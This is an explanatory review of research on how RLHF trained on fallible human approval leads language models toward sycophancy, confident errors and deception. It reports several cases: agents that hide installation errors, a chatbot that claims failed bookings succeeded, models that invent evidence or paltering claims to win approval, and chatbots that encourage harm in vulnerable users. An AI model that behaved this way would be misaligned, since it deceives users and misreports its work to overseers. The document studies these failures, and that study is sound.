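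Suppose that 70% of agreeing answers are persuasive and beat a correction 73% of the time, while the other 30% contain an obvious blunder and lose 98% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 52% of comparisons overall. But the persuasive ones score about 1 point above a correction and the ones with blunders about 4 points below it, so their average score is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5 relative to a correction.

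In the earlier example, some raters noticed the error in an answer and others missed it, so their votes were mixed before the reward model assigned a score, which limited the effect of severe reactions. Here, nearly all raters reject the same few answers, so the reward model learns to give those answers very low scores.

Strong optimisation can increase the share of agreeing answers even when the mean gap is negative. If the starting model agrees 20% of the time, very weak optimisation (β = 0.1) slightly reduces that share, to 19.6%. At β = 5, the share rises to 96%. Almost all of these answers are the persuasive kind, because training has removed the blunders and multiplied the agreeing answers that raters tend to like. Shapira and colleagues also show that the direction of the change can reverse as β grows, because a few high-scoring answers come to dominate the average.

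### Tests on existing reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions to which a user had added a mistaken view. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In another version, the user challenges the chatbot's first answer and asks whether it is sure.

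For each prompt, the team instructed a language model to write 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that were accurate. They scored the answers with three public reward models trained on human comparisons. The corrections had the higher average score on most prompts, but the agreeing answers did on roughly 30% to 40%. That share was slightly higher when the user challenged the chatbot's first answer. It was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

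The team next tested whether the gap predicts the effect of optimisation. They split the prompts into those with a positive gap and those with a negative gap, had a different language model write N answers to each prompt, and kept the answer the reward model scored highest. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with users' mistakes more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on prompts with a negative gap. This may help explain why Sharma and colleagues found that one preference model could either increase or reduce sycophancy, since the effect depends on the prompts and the available answers.

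The test is less demanding than it sounds because the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the answers. It mainly shows that a gap measured on one model's scripted answers predicts the effect on another model's ordinary answers. The team did not measure what human raters preferred on these prompts, so the link between raters' choices and the reward gap depends on the theorems.

### A penalty for agreement

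Shapira and colleagues also derived a correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. They subtract a penalty, λ, from the reward of any answer that agrees with a user's false belief:

λ = max(0, (1/β) × log(m₁ ÷ m₀))

The model trained with this penalty is the closest to the ordinary result of RLHF among all models that agree with a given false belief no more often than the starting model does. The penalty is zero if training would not increase agreement anyway. In the worked example, applying the penalty to confident wrong answers would give a λ of 0.57, equal to the reward gap, and return their share to 20%. The share would not fall further, because the penalty only prevents increases over the starting model's rate.

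A developer would need to know which user beliefs are false and have a program that reliably detects agreement. Neutral answers can be hard to tell from mildly supportive ones, and training against a faulty detector could teach a model to agree in ways the detector misses. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would also take a lot of computation, so the team derived a version with a single penalty that limits agreement on average. They have not trained a model with either version, though they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a reward model selected the best of several answers.

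They also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers. Such a rater shares the user's mistakes, so an answer that agrees with the user also agrees with the rater. If they are right, having different people write the prompts and rate the answers would keep some of the bias out of the preference data.

### From agreement to confidence

Most of this mathematics also applies to confident wrong answers. The first theorem holds for any behaviour, and the argument about mixed pairs holds for any two groups of answers to the same prompt. The figure of 30% to 40% does not apply, because it measures agreement, though Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gap may reflect a preference for assertive or unhedged wording, since answers written to support the user may also have sounded more encouraging.

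The penalty on hedges that Fein and colleagues found is more direct evidence of a reward gap for confidence. In another test, they added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the right answer and recorded which version each reward model scored highest. A well-calibrated reward model would give its highest score to the high-confidence version on questions where it could identify the right answer, and to the low-confidence version on the others. For the models tested, the correlation between the confidence level scored highest and success at identifying the right answer was at most 0.35, and close to zero for the weakest model.

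Unlike agreement with a false belief, confidence is often appropriate. Suppose a model can word the same answer with or without a hedge. In the formula for perceived value, the terms for content and noticed error are then the same for both wordings, which differ only by the bonus for confidence. The reward model would therefore favour the confident wording whether the answer had a 95% or a 30% chance of being right. Training could encourage well-placed hedges only if raters punished confident errors more than hedged ones, and noticed them often enough for the extra penalty to matter. A flat penalty on confidence would not solve this, because it would also discourage confidence in right answers.

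### Raters who see only part of what happened

The cases so far assume that raters see the whole answer. When an AI agent installs software or searches the web, however, a rater may see only a log or a final report. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study RLHF in this situation in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assume that the rater guesses what happened from the visible evidence and judges the agent by the average value of the possibilities. Under this assumption, training favours whatever looks best to the rater.

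Lang and colleagues define the overestimation error as the amount by which the rater overvalues what happened, and the underestimation error as the amount by which the rater undervalues it. They then compare the average errors under two policies, or ways of behaving, and define two failures:

- *Deceptive inflation* occurs when a policy increases overestimation and looks better to the rater than the reference policy.
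- *Overjustification* occurs when a policy reduces underestimation but is truly worse than the reference policy.

Neither definition requires that the AI intend to deceive. An agent that overjustifies gives the rater accurate information, but does the task less well in order to provide it. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work was done, leaving no time to plan the next step.

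They proved that if RLHF selects a policy that is not truly best, and would reject one that is, the selected policy must show at least one of these failures relative to the rejected one. The theorem requires that the same events always produce the same evidence. The proof follows from a simple identity:

perceived value − true value = overestimation − underestimation

The selected policy looks better than the truly best one but is worse, so its apparent value minus its true value must be larger. This requires more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

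In one example, an agent installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, a package that needs them. It can stop after the drivers, attempt CUDA with normal error messages, or attempt it with error messages switched off. Installing only the drivers is worth 1 point, and installing both is worth 11. A failed attempt at CUDA brings the total to −4, or −5 if the agent hid the failure. If the log mentions only the drivers, the rater can't tell whether the agent stopped or hid a failure, and thinks the two equally likely. With a 50% chance that CUDA installs successfully, the average values are as follows:

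| What the agent does | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stops after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Attempts CUDA and shows errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Attempts CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |

RLHF therefore teaches the agent to hide errors, which is deceptive inflation. The rater is already suspicious, but not suspicious enough. Let h be the probability that the rater assigns to a hidden failure when the log is silent, and r the extra cost of hiding one. Hiding errors pays whenever

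h < 5 ÷ (5 + r)

With r at 1, the rater would have to be more than 83% sure that silence meant a hidden failure before honest logging won.

A suspicious rater can also lead RLHF to select the wrong policy. In a second example, an agent installs the programming language Python and can add a package called NumPy. A successful installation of NumPy leaves no message by default, but the agent can print a long log that the user does not want. Suppose NumPy installs successfully 90% of the time and printing the log lowers the reward by 1 point. Lang and colleagues' formula then gives a threshold of 70%. If the rater thinks there is less than a 70% chance that no message means NumPy was installed, RLHF selects an agent that prints the log, which is overjustification. If the rater thinks the chance is higher, RLHF selects an agent that never tries to install NumPy and lets the rater assume it did.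 Neither agent follows the best policy, which is to install NumPy without printing the log.

A perfectly rational rater who knew exactly how the agent behaved would avoid both failures, because their estimates would be right on average. But they would have to track every change in the agent's behavior during training.

### Correcting for what raters believe

If developers knew what raters believed, they could take those beliefs into account when interpreting the ratings. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives the example of a simulated robot hand meant to grasp a ball. Raters who watched it on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew that these raters thought the hand was holding the ball could treat their approval as approval of grasping, rather than of what the hand actually did.

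Lang and Forré describe behaviour as a set of features, such as whether a proof is correct, and assume that raters add up the value of the features they believe are present. A developer who knows all of those beliefs can infer from the ratings how much raters value each feature. The inference is complete only if raters see behaviour varied enough to separate the features. If raters always believed that confident answers were correct and hedged ones were not, a developer could not tell from their ratings whether they valued confidence or correctness.

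Lang and colleagues found a similar limit. In simulations of their two installation examples, a version of RLHF that took the rater's beliefs into account selected the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF failed. In the fourth, it still learned to hide errors. Some pairs of reward functions produced exactly the same choices, so no amount of data could have distinguished them. Lang and colleagues also knew the simulated rater's beliefs exactly, which would never be true of real raters.

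### What the models assume

The standard model assumes that a rater has a settled value for each answer and that the rater's choices depart from those values only at random. Wu's raters rarely reported that answers had been swapped, which casts doubt on this assumption. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' inconsistency varied more between topics than between people, so a developer could not correct for it by giving each rater a fixed level of reliability.

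Lang and colleagues assume that raters weigh every possibility. They call this assumption unrealistic but optimistic, and they expect problems in practice to be at least as bad as in their analysis.

Shapira and colleagues also idealise training in their theorems by assuming unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can represent any set of scores, and a language model that reaches the exact optimum. Real reward models generalise from limited data, so they can acquire biases their raters lack, as may have happened with jargon. Language models can also exploit reward model errors that are unrelated to raters, and training often stops well short of the optimum. The 81% in the worked example is therefore not a forecast for any real system.

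That example also holds the detection rate at 20%. When developers repeat rating and training, later raters see the answers that earlier training favoured. If the errors in those answers are mainly ones that raters miss, a detection rate measured at the start will be too high for every later round.

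## Experiments that train models on fallible human judgement

In theory, a model trained on raters' approval should learn to make the errors that raters don't notice. Researchers have tested this by training small language models on approval and comparing each model before and after. Most of these experiments used simulated approval, because collecting new human ratings after every round of training is slow and expensive. The trained models often make more false claims, or make them more convincingly, but the size of the effect depends heavily on what the judge can check.

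### Wrong answers that people accept

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two tasks with known right answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and wrote an argument for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words. In the second, a model wrote a Python program to solve a difficult puzzle. The team counted a program as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the puzzle, about 34 on average.

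For the questions, the team tried one reward model trained to imitate people's verdicts on earlier arguments and another trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, the comparison site now called LMArena. For programs, the team had too few human ratings to fit a reward model, so it watched how people check code. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This rule's correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

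Real people then judged the models' answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing which answers came from a trained model. The 35 people who judged the arguments, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes and could consult the passage. The 10 who judged the programs, all students with Python experience, had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

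| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on earlier arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

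The models' correctness barely changed. For programs, approval and evaluators' errors both rose by about 14 points, which implies that nearly all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the trained model's errors had become harder to catch. Training lowered the share of wrong programs that evaluators detected from about 70% to 52%, whereas simple calculations about RLHF hold this rate fixed.

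Evaluators' comments help to explain why. Before training, the model sometimes defended one answer and then switched to defending the other, or cited evidence that made no sense. After training, it consistently defended the wrong answer, using selected quotations or invented evidence. In one case it made up figures for how much free access to research journals would add to national economies, and the evaluator gave those figures as a reason for agreeing.

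The trained model's programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. They also contained fewer of the mistakes that people look for first. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test that the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full test set. The earlier model's program for the same puzzle passed 58% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

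Limited time was probably an important cause. Most people would need about a quarter of an hour to read one of these passages, and evaluators used all of their three minutes. After the model's training, they spent slightly longer on programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not trying less hard. Excessive trust in AI is a less likely explanation, because the team had dismissed people who blindly agreed with the model in a trial round. A liking for authoritative prose could have made the arguments more convincing, but it can't explain much about the programs. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit, the evaluators' expertise or the tone of the answers, so they can't say how much each contributed.

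When models were trained directly on correctness in a control experiment, acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than it had under the flawed rewards. These models gave more correct answers, but their arguments were generally unconvincing and often left evaluators unsure.

### A flaw in the training set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the question-answering model had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The code cut passages to about a tenth of their average length before passing them to the model. GPT-4o rated 86% to 89% of the shortened passages as missing information needed to answer the question. The reward model received no passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but not for being true. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the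 training, the model chose the same letter for about 98% of its answers.

The team then corrected the Chatbot Arena version. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, gave both the language model and the reward model the whole passage, and asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original. Most of the gain came from the full passages, since accuracy stayed close to chance when the team shortened them again and kept the other changes. But even with short passages, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result also depended on the older model or its prompt.

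Wen's team replied that the missing text was part of the design, because a person with limited time can't check a long article either, and that companies with less computing power may also have to shorten the text they give their models. A judge who can't check the facts is indeed the case that matters most here. But the 2024 paper presented its training as standard practice and did not mention the missing text, and a developer who noticed that a model was not getting most of the passage would normally fix it.

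The critique is a stronger objection to the claim that ordinary RLHF misleads people than to the finding that people accepted more of these models' errors. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether the errors that remained in their corrected model were also harder to catch. They found milder problems in the programming experiment but did not retrain a model for it. That experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the puzzle descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that confused evaluators.

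Chandna and colleagues' corrected experiment suggests that training a model to win approval makes it more accurate when the model can find the right answer and the evaluator can check its argument. In the experiment, the model and the reward model both had the passage, and training made the model more truthful. If either had lacked the passage, a plausible argument would often have been the best available way to earn the reward.

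In an experiment that used real preference data throughout, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024, *More RLHF, More Trust?*) trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters on HH-RLHF. The models' accuracy on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions, fell by an average of 25%. Most of the fall came while the models were learning to imitate the chosen answers, before they had learned from any comparison with rejected ones. The imitation may therefore have done more harm than the raters' preferences. The models are also several generations old now.

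### Simulated users who press thumbs up

The evaluators in Wen's experiment wanted to find the right answer and earned more when they did, but chatbot users may reward an answer because it pleases them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from simulated users. Llama 3 8B also simulated most of the users, while GPT-4o-mini simulated those who asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. After each round, the team retrained the chatbot on the conversations with the best and worst feedback.

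Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the starting model had safety training and behaved well in nearly all the settings. In conversations modelled on therapy, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use or violence when users wanted encouragement. In political conversations, it learned to agree strongly with extreme views. In a setting that Williams and colleagues call unrealistic, it learned to play down the risks of harmful actions when users who took those actions would later give it better ratings.

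The booking setting is closest to the problem of errors that raters can't see. A user asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Users tended to give a thumbs down when the chatbot reported the error, so training taught it to say that the booking had succeeded. This is a simple case of the deceptive inflation that Lang and colleagues describe in theory. Lack of information is enough to cause it, and even a cautious user could have made the same mistake.

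In the therapy setting, the team also tested what happens when only some users reward harmful answers. Background notes implied that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. When these vulnerable users made up only 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and still gave everyone else appropriate advice. It could do this even without notes that described users as gullible.

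A small group of unusual raters can therefore matter even when most raters give good feedback, if the model can recognise the group. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) similarly found that a model trained on its conversations with simulated users became less honest when 10% of those users were biased. Paid raters are harder to single out, because a model usually has no information about who will judge its answer. Williams and colleagues point out that raters who also write the prompts are an exception, because they reveal something about themselves in doing so.

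Attempts to prevent the behaviour often failed. Adding standard safety data during training had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the total. The team also had an AI judge remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by mentioning bad weather at the destination. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change in the trained models.

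The obvious objection is that the team built the reward for bad behaviour into the experiment by choosing how its simulated users would respond. Williams and colleagues reply that an experiment with real users would be expensive and ethically difficult, and that the 2% result holds as long as a few real users respond like the simulated ones. They also repeated the training on Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, and again found much more problematic behaviour. They cite the human evaluation by Wen's team as support. That support is now weaker than it seemed in 2024, because Micah Carroll, joint first author of the Williams paper, later co-wrote the critique of Wen's experiment.

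### A measure of indifference to truth

A model that makes more false claims may have become worse at telling true from false, or it may have stopped reporting what it can tell. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to separate these possibilities. Their title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true. They measure it with a Bullshit Index:

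Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the probability that a model gives to a statement and whether it tells the user that the statement is true. The team measured the probability by asking the model a multiple-choice question and recording how likely it was to choose each option. The index is near 0 when the model's claims closely follow its probabilities and near 1 when the two are almost unrelated. A model that systematically lied, by claiming the opposite of what it considered likely, would also score near 0 because its claims would still depend on its probabilities.

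Suppose a shopping assistant gives half the statements about its products a 90% chance of being true and the other half a 10% chance. If it affirms all the likely statements and no others, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it also affirms 60% of the unlikely ones, r falls to 0.5 and the index rises to 0.5.

Liang and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B before and after RLHF that rewarded users' immediate satisfaction. The models played shopping assistants. Users could see only the prices of three products and asked about a feature they wanted. The team controlled what the assistant knew about this feature in the cheapest product, and recorded how often it claimed that the product had the feature. For Llama 3, the results were as follows:

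| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

RLHF also raised the Bullshit Index by 0.285. The models' internal probabilities changed less than their claims did, so Liang and colleagues conclude that training made the models less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it. But the index can't show whether a model chooses its false claims carefully. An assistant that says yes to nearly everything will score high because its claims hardly vary, and the table suggests that much of the change was of this kind.

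The share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%. The simplest explanation is that users couldn't inspect the products, so they rated a false yes above a less pleasant but honest no. Overly trusting users would be easier to fool, but this experiment didn't vary trust. Training also made weasel words, such as "studies suggest" and "may help in some cases", 26.8% more frequent, so it didn't simply replace doubt with certainty. Unlike honest hedges, weasel words make a claim vaguer without telling the user how likely it is to be true.

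The most damaging change was an increase in paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. An adviser palters by praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risk. Paltering rose by 57.8% in the shopping task, and its estimated harm to users nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89 on the team's scale of decision quality. The estimated harm from unverified claims hardly changed. This fits Wen's finding that training can make errors harder to notice as well as more common.

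The figures for paltering and weasel words are less certain than those for false product claims, because they rely on an AI judge's labels and people rarely agreed on how to label these behaviours. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, human labellers scored between 0.03 and 0.18. The AI judge matched the human majority 70% to 90% of the time. The increases were much smaller outside the shopping task the model was trained on. They were roughly 8% to 10% in conversations with 100 other kinds of assistant and roughly 4% to 10% on political questions.

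### Customers, voters and social media users

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained newer models to win over simulated audiences. Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B wrote pairs of sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, gave their thoughts on each pair and chose one. The team then trained each model to write more like the winners and to predict the audience's thoughts. The instructions told the models to stay truthful. An AI judge looked for five kinds of harmful content in the results:

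| Share of texts with the problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

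El and Zou emphasise relative increases, such as the 188.6% rise in disinformation in Qwen's posts. In absolute terms, that is about three posts in a hundred. The link between approval and false claims is also inconsistent. Training improved Qwen's chance of winning a sales contest by only half a percentage point, yet misrepresentation in its pitches rose by about 40%. Llama's posts won more approval after training but contained less disinformation.

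Real people compared product descriptions that Llama wrote before and after this training. They preferred the later descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), so the approval of simulated customers partly carried over to real people. El and Zou did not test whether people noticed the false claims or would have minded them.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a study in which 76,977 people encountered arguments on political issues from 19 language models. Further training and prompting increased persuasiveness far more than model size did. This doesn't show that training models on human approval makes them less accurate, because a persuasive argument can be true.

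### A juror who is hard to convince

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, compared training against a neutral judge with training against a sceptical one. They used records of trials at London's Old Bailey from 1674 to 1913. A small model, Qwen3 4B or 8B, played the prosecutor and had three turns to persuade a juror to convict. A larger AI model played the juror and stated a probability of conviction after each turn. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was the rise in that probability:

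reward = final probability − starting probability

The neutral juror started at 0.5 and the stubborn one at 0.1. Each trial came with a fixed list of evidence, so the team could identify anything the prosecutor invented. After 100 training steps, 73% of the 4B model's cases contained a fabrication if it had trained against the neutral juror, and almost all did if it had trained against the stubborn one. With the stubborn juror, the prosecutor invented about one piece of evidence per case before training and more than six afterwards.

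The stubborn juror doubted the defendant's guilt, not the reliability of AI, so the result is only a rough guide to how raters sceptical of AI would behave. A prosecutor could also earn a larger reward from the stubborn juror, because it could raise that juror's estimate of the probability of guilt by up to 0.9, compared with at most 0.5 for the neutral juror.

The strategies associated with larger shifts in the juror's opinion included logical arguments as well as misrepresentation and invented evidence. Because the reward did not distinguish honest strategies from deceptive ones, training favoured whichever the model found most easily. The team added a penalty for each misleading or coercive strategy, and after 200 steps the 4B model used 57% fewer of them. It still became more persuasive during training, but less so than without the penalty.

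The fabrications also became cruder. When Wei and colleagues had their prosecutor models assess invented claims from different stages of training, the models recognised the later ones as false more easily. In Wen's experiment, by contrast, errors became harder to spot. The judges may explain the difference. Wen's reward for programs included two real tests, so a wrong program had to pass them. The juror often accepted crude fabrications, so training put little pressure on the model to make them subtler. The juror could find fabrications when asked to look for them, since the same AI model later counted them for the team.

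Training also made the prosecutor models worse at recognising fabricated claims, including their own, so some of the inventions may have been mistakes rather than deliberate lies. But models that the team also trained to detect fabrications became almost perfect at it and still used nearly as many misleading strategies as before. Liang and colleagues similarly found that a model's claims can differ from what it internally treats as likely.

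### Trusting raters and sceptical raters

No published experiment appears to have trained one model on ratings from people who trust AI and another on ratings from people who doubt it, then compared the two. Williams's simulation comes close, because it described its gullible users as too dependent on the chatbot. But the team also wrote these users' feedback to reward encouragement, so the effect of trusting the chatbot can't be separated from the effect of wanting its approval.

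The evidence on sceptical raters is mixed. In Beck's experiment, people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, so a model trained on their ratings should gain less from errors that others would miss. But Wei's stubborn juror was harder to persuade and no better at checking, and the model responded by fabricating more. If the same is true of people, scepticism would help only when it leads raters to check more carefully. A rater who marks every answer down, or who demands more evidence without verifying it, could make a model less honest.

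A direct test would measure raters' attitudes beforehand and have trusting and sceptical raters judge the same pairs of answers. Researchers could then train one copy of a model on each group's choices and test both copies on new questions with known answers. If the copies differed in accuracy, the cause could be trust or something that goes with it, such as knowledge of AI. Randomly assigning raters to see the system succeed or fail beforehand, as Dandekar and colleagues did with their simulated car, would deal with that problem.

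The effect of confident wording is nearly as uncertain. None of these experiments rewarded two sets of answers that differed only in how confident they sounded, then measured what the models learned. Training methods meant to restore calibration change the reward for stated confidence, but they are designed to correct the bias rather than to test whether it came from raters. The invented statistics in Wen's experiment probably benefited from sounding authoritative, but they also looked like evidence to evaluators, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

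Most of these experiments also trained models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, which were far less capable than the leading models of 2026. A stronger model can more often earn approval by being right, as Chandna and colleagues' model did when they gave it the full passage. It can also write better arguments for a wrong answer when the judge cannot check the answer.

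## What happened in deployed chatbots and public rankings

Evidence also comes from real users outside these experiments. OpenAI has described how a ChatGPT update trained partly on users' votes went wrong, and public ranking sites publish how ordinary people vote when comparing two models.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, and OpenAI found that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see a problem, and it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

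In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave more detail a few days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The GPT‑4o update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. It also changed how the model used memory and brought in fresher data.

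An extra signal can increase sycophancy even if the existing signals still penalise it. A simple version of the combined reward is

total reward = (1 − w) × primary signal + w × user votes

where w is the share of the weight given to votes. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, while the votes score it 2 points above. The flattering answer then earns the higher total whenever w is more than one third. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI did not publish the real weights.

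OpenAI knew what it had changed and could see that the new model was more sycophantic, but its explanation of the cause was partly conjecture. In what it called an early assessment, it said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have weakened the primary signal, which had limited sycophancy. It thought the votes had "likely" amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. Separating these causes would have required retraining the model without the votes but with the other changes, and OpenAI reported no such test.

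There is better evidence that users' approval misled OpenAI when it decided to release the model. Its automated tests generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, the small group who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not identify sycophancy. OpenAI followed the users' response and released the model, which it later said was the wrong decision.

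The A/B test was a poor check on the training because it used some of the same kinds of feedback, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. If those votes favoured flattery during training, they would have favoured it in the test too. But user feedback was also among the signals OpenAI was monitoring when it recognised the problem two days after the release. People may like a single flattering answer but come to dislike a chatbot that keeps flattering them.

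OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give expert testers' impressions more weight, and block a release over problems such as deception or unreliability even when A/B tests looked good. It planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but did not say it would stop training on votes. It also promised to announce small updates. Its *Deployment safety* page lists separate documents for incremental GPT-6 updates in October 2026, so it seems to have kept at least that promise.

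### Users who hear that they were right

OpenAI's account cannot show whether users voted for flattery because they trusted an algorithm or because people like flattery from anyone. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating these explanations. In two experiments, 1,605 people imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that supported or criticised what they had done. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a supportive or critical chatbot over eight rounds.

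In all three experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher for quality. After the live conversations, the difference was 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. People who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot also trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They were about one point more convinced that they had been right, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends.

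In the second experiment, the team told some of the 801 participants that the reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. People rated the quality of the same text 0.64 points lower when they thought an AI had written it, but the label had no reliable effect on how far the reply changed their view of the dispute. Sycophancy raised the quality rating by 0.90 points. The bias against AI would cancel out in a comparison between two AI answers, but the bonus for sycophancy would not.

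People's attitudes to AI mattered more for persuasion than for ratings. In the first experiment, sycophantic replies did more to convince people they were right if they viewed AI favourably. In the second, the replies had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. But none of the traits Cheng and colleagues measured reliably changed how much people's ratings favoured sycophantic replies. Developers are therefore unlikely to remove this preference from their data just by recruiting raters sceptical of AI.

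The experiments compared supportive replies with disapproving ones and included no neutral reply. Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title gives the instructions for the live chatbots. One chatbot had to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some participants may have disliked being scolded more than they enjoyed being praised. Participants were also judging advice about themselves, or imagining that it was about them, so the results are a better guide to how chatbot users vote than to how paid raters judge answers given to strangers.

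### How votes become a ranking

On Arena, formerly LMArena and before that Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt and vote between answers from two unnamed models. The site fits a Bradley-Terry model to these votes, with one score for each chatbot rather than one for each answer. A chatbot therefore gains more by beating a strong opponent than a weak one.

In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the group then behind the site, added four features of style to the formula:

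P(A beats B) = σ(β(A) − β(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here β is a model's strength after allowing for style, each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature, and each γ is that feature's weight. The features are length, headings, bold text and lists. The site measures a difference in length relative to the combined length of both answers:

(length of A − length of B) ÷ (length of A + length of B)

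This gives a length difference of 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens. The site then rescales the differences to make the weights comparable. Length had by far the largest weight, at 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031. If two models were otherwise equal, a rescaled length difference of 1 would give the longer answer about a 56% chance of winning.

Even so, controlling for style moved some models a long way:

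| Model | Original rank | Rank after controlling for style |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

The adjusted ranking may not match the true order of quality. LMSYS points out that a longer answer may be better because it explains its reasoning, in which case the adjustment removes some credit the model deserved. The adjustment also doesn't correct for any advantage a model gets from sounding confident or from voters missing its errors.

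LMArena's later study of tone, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, used a language model to sort answers from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Tone had small weights once LMArena controlled for length and formatting (0.029 for very positive answers and −0.026 for neutral ones), so much of this advantage may have come from other differences between the answers. The number of emojis made almost no difference. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, which LMArena attributes to users who ask a chatbot to make fun of them.

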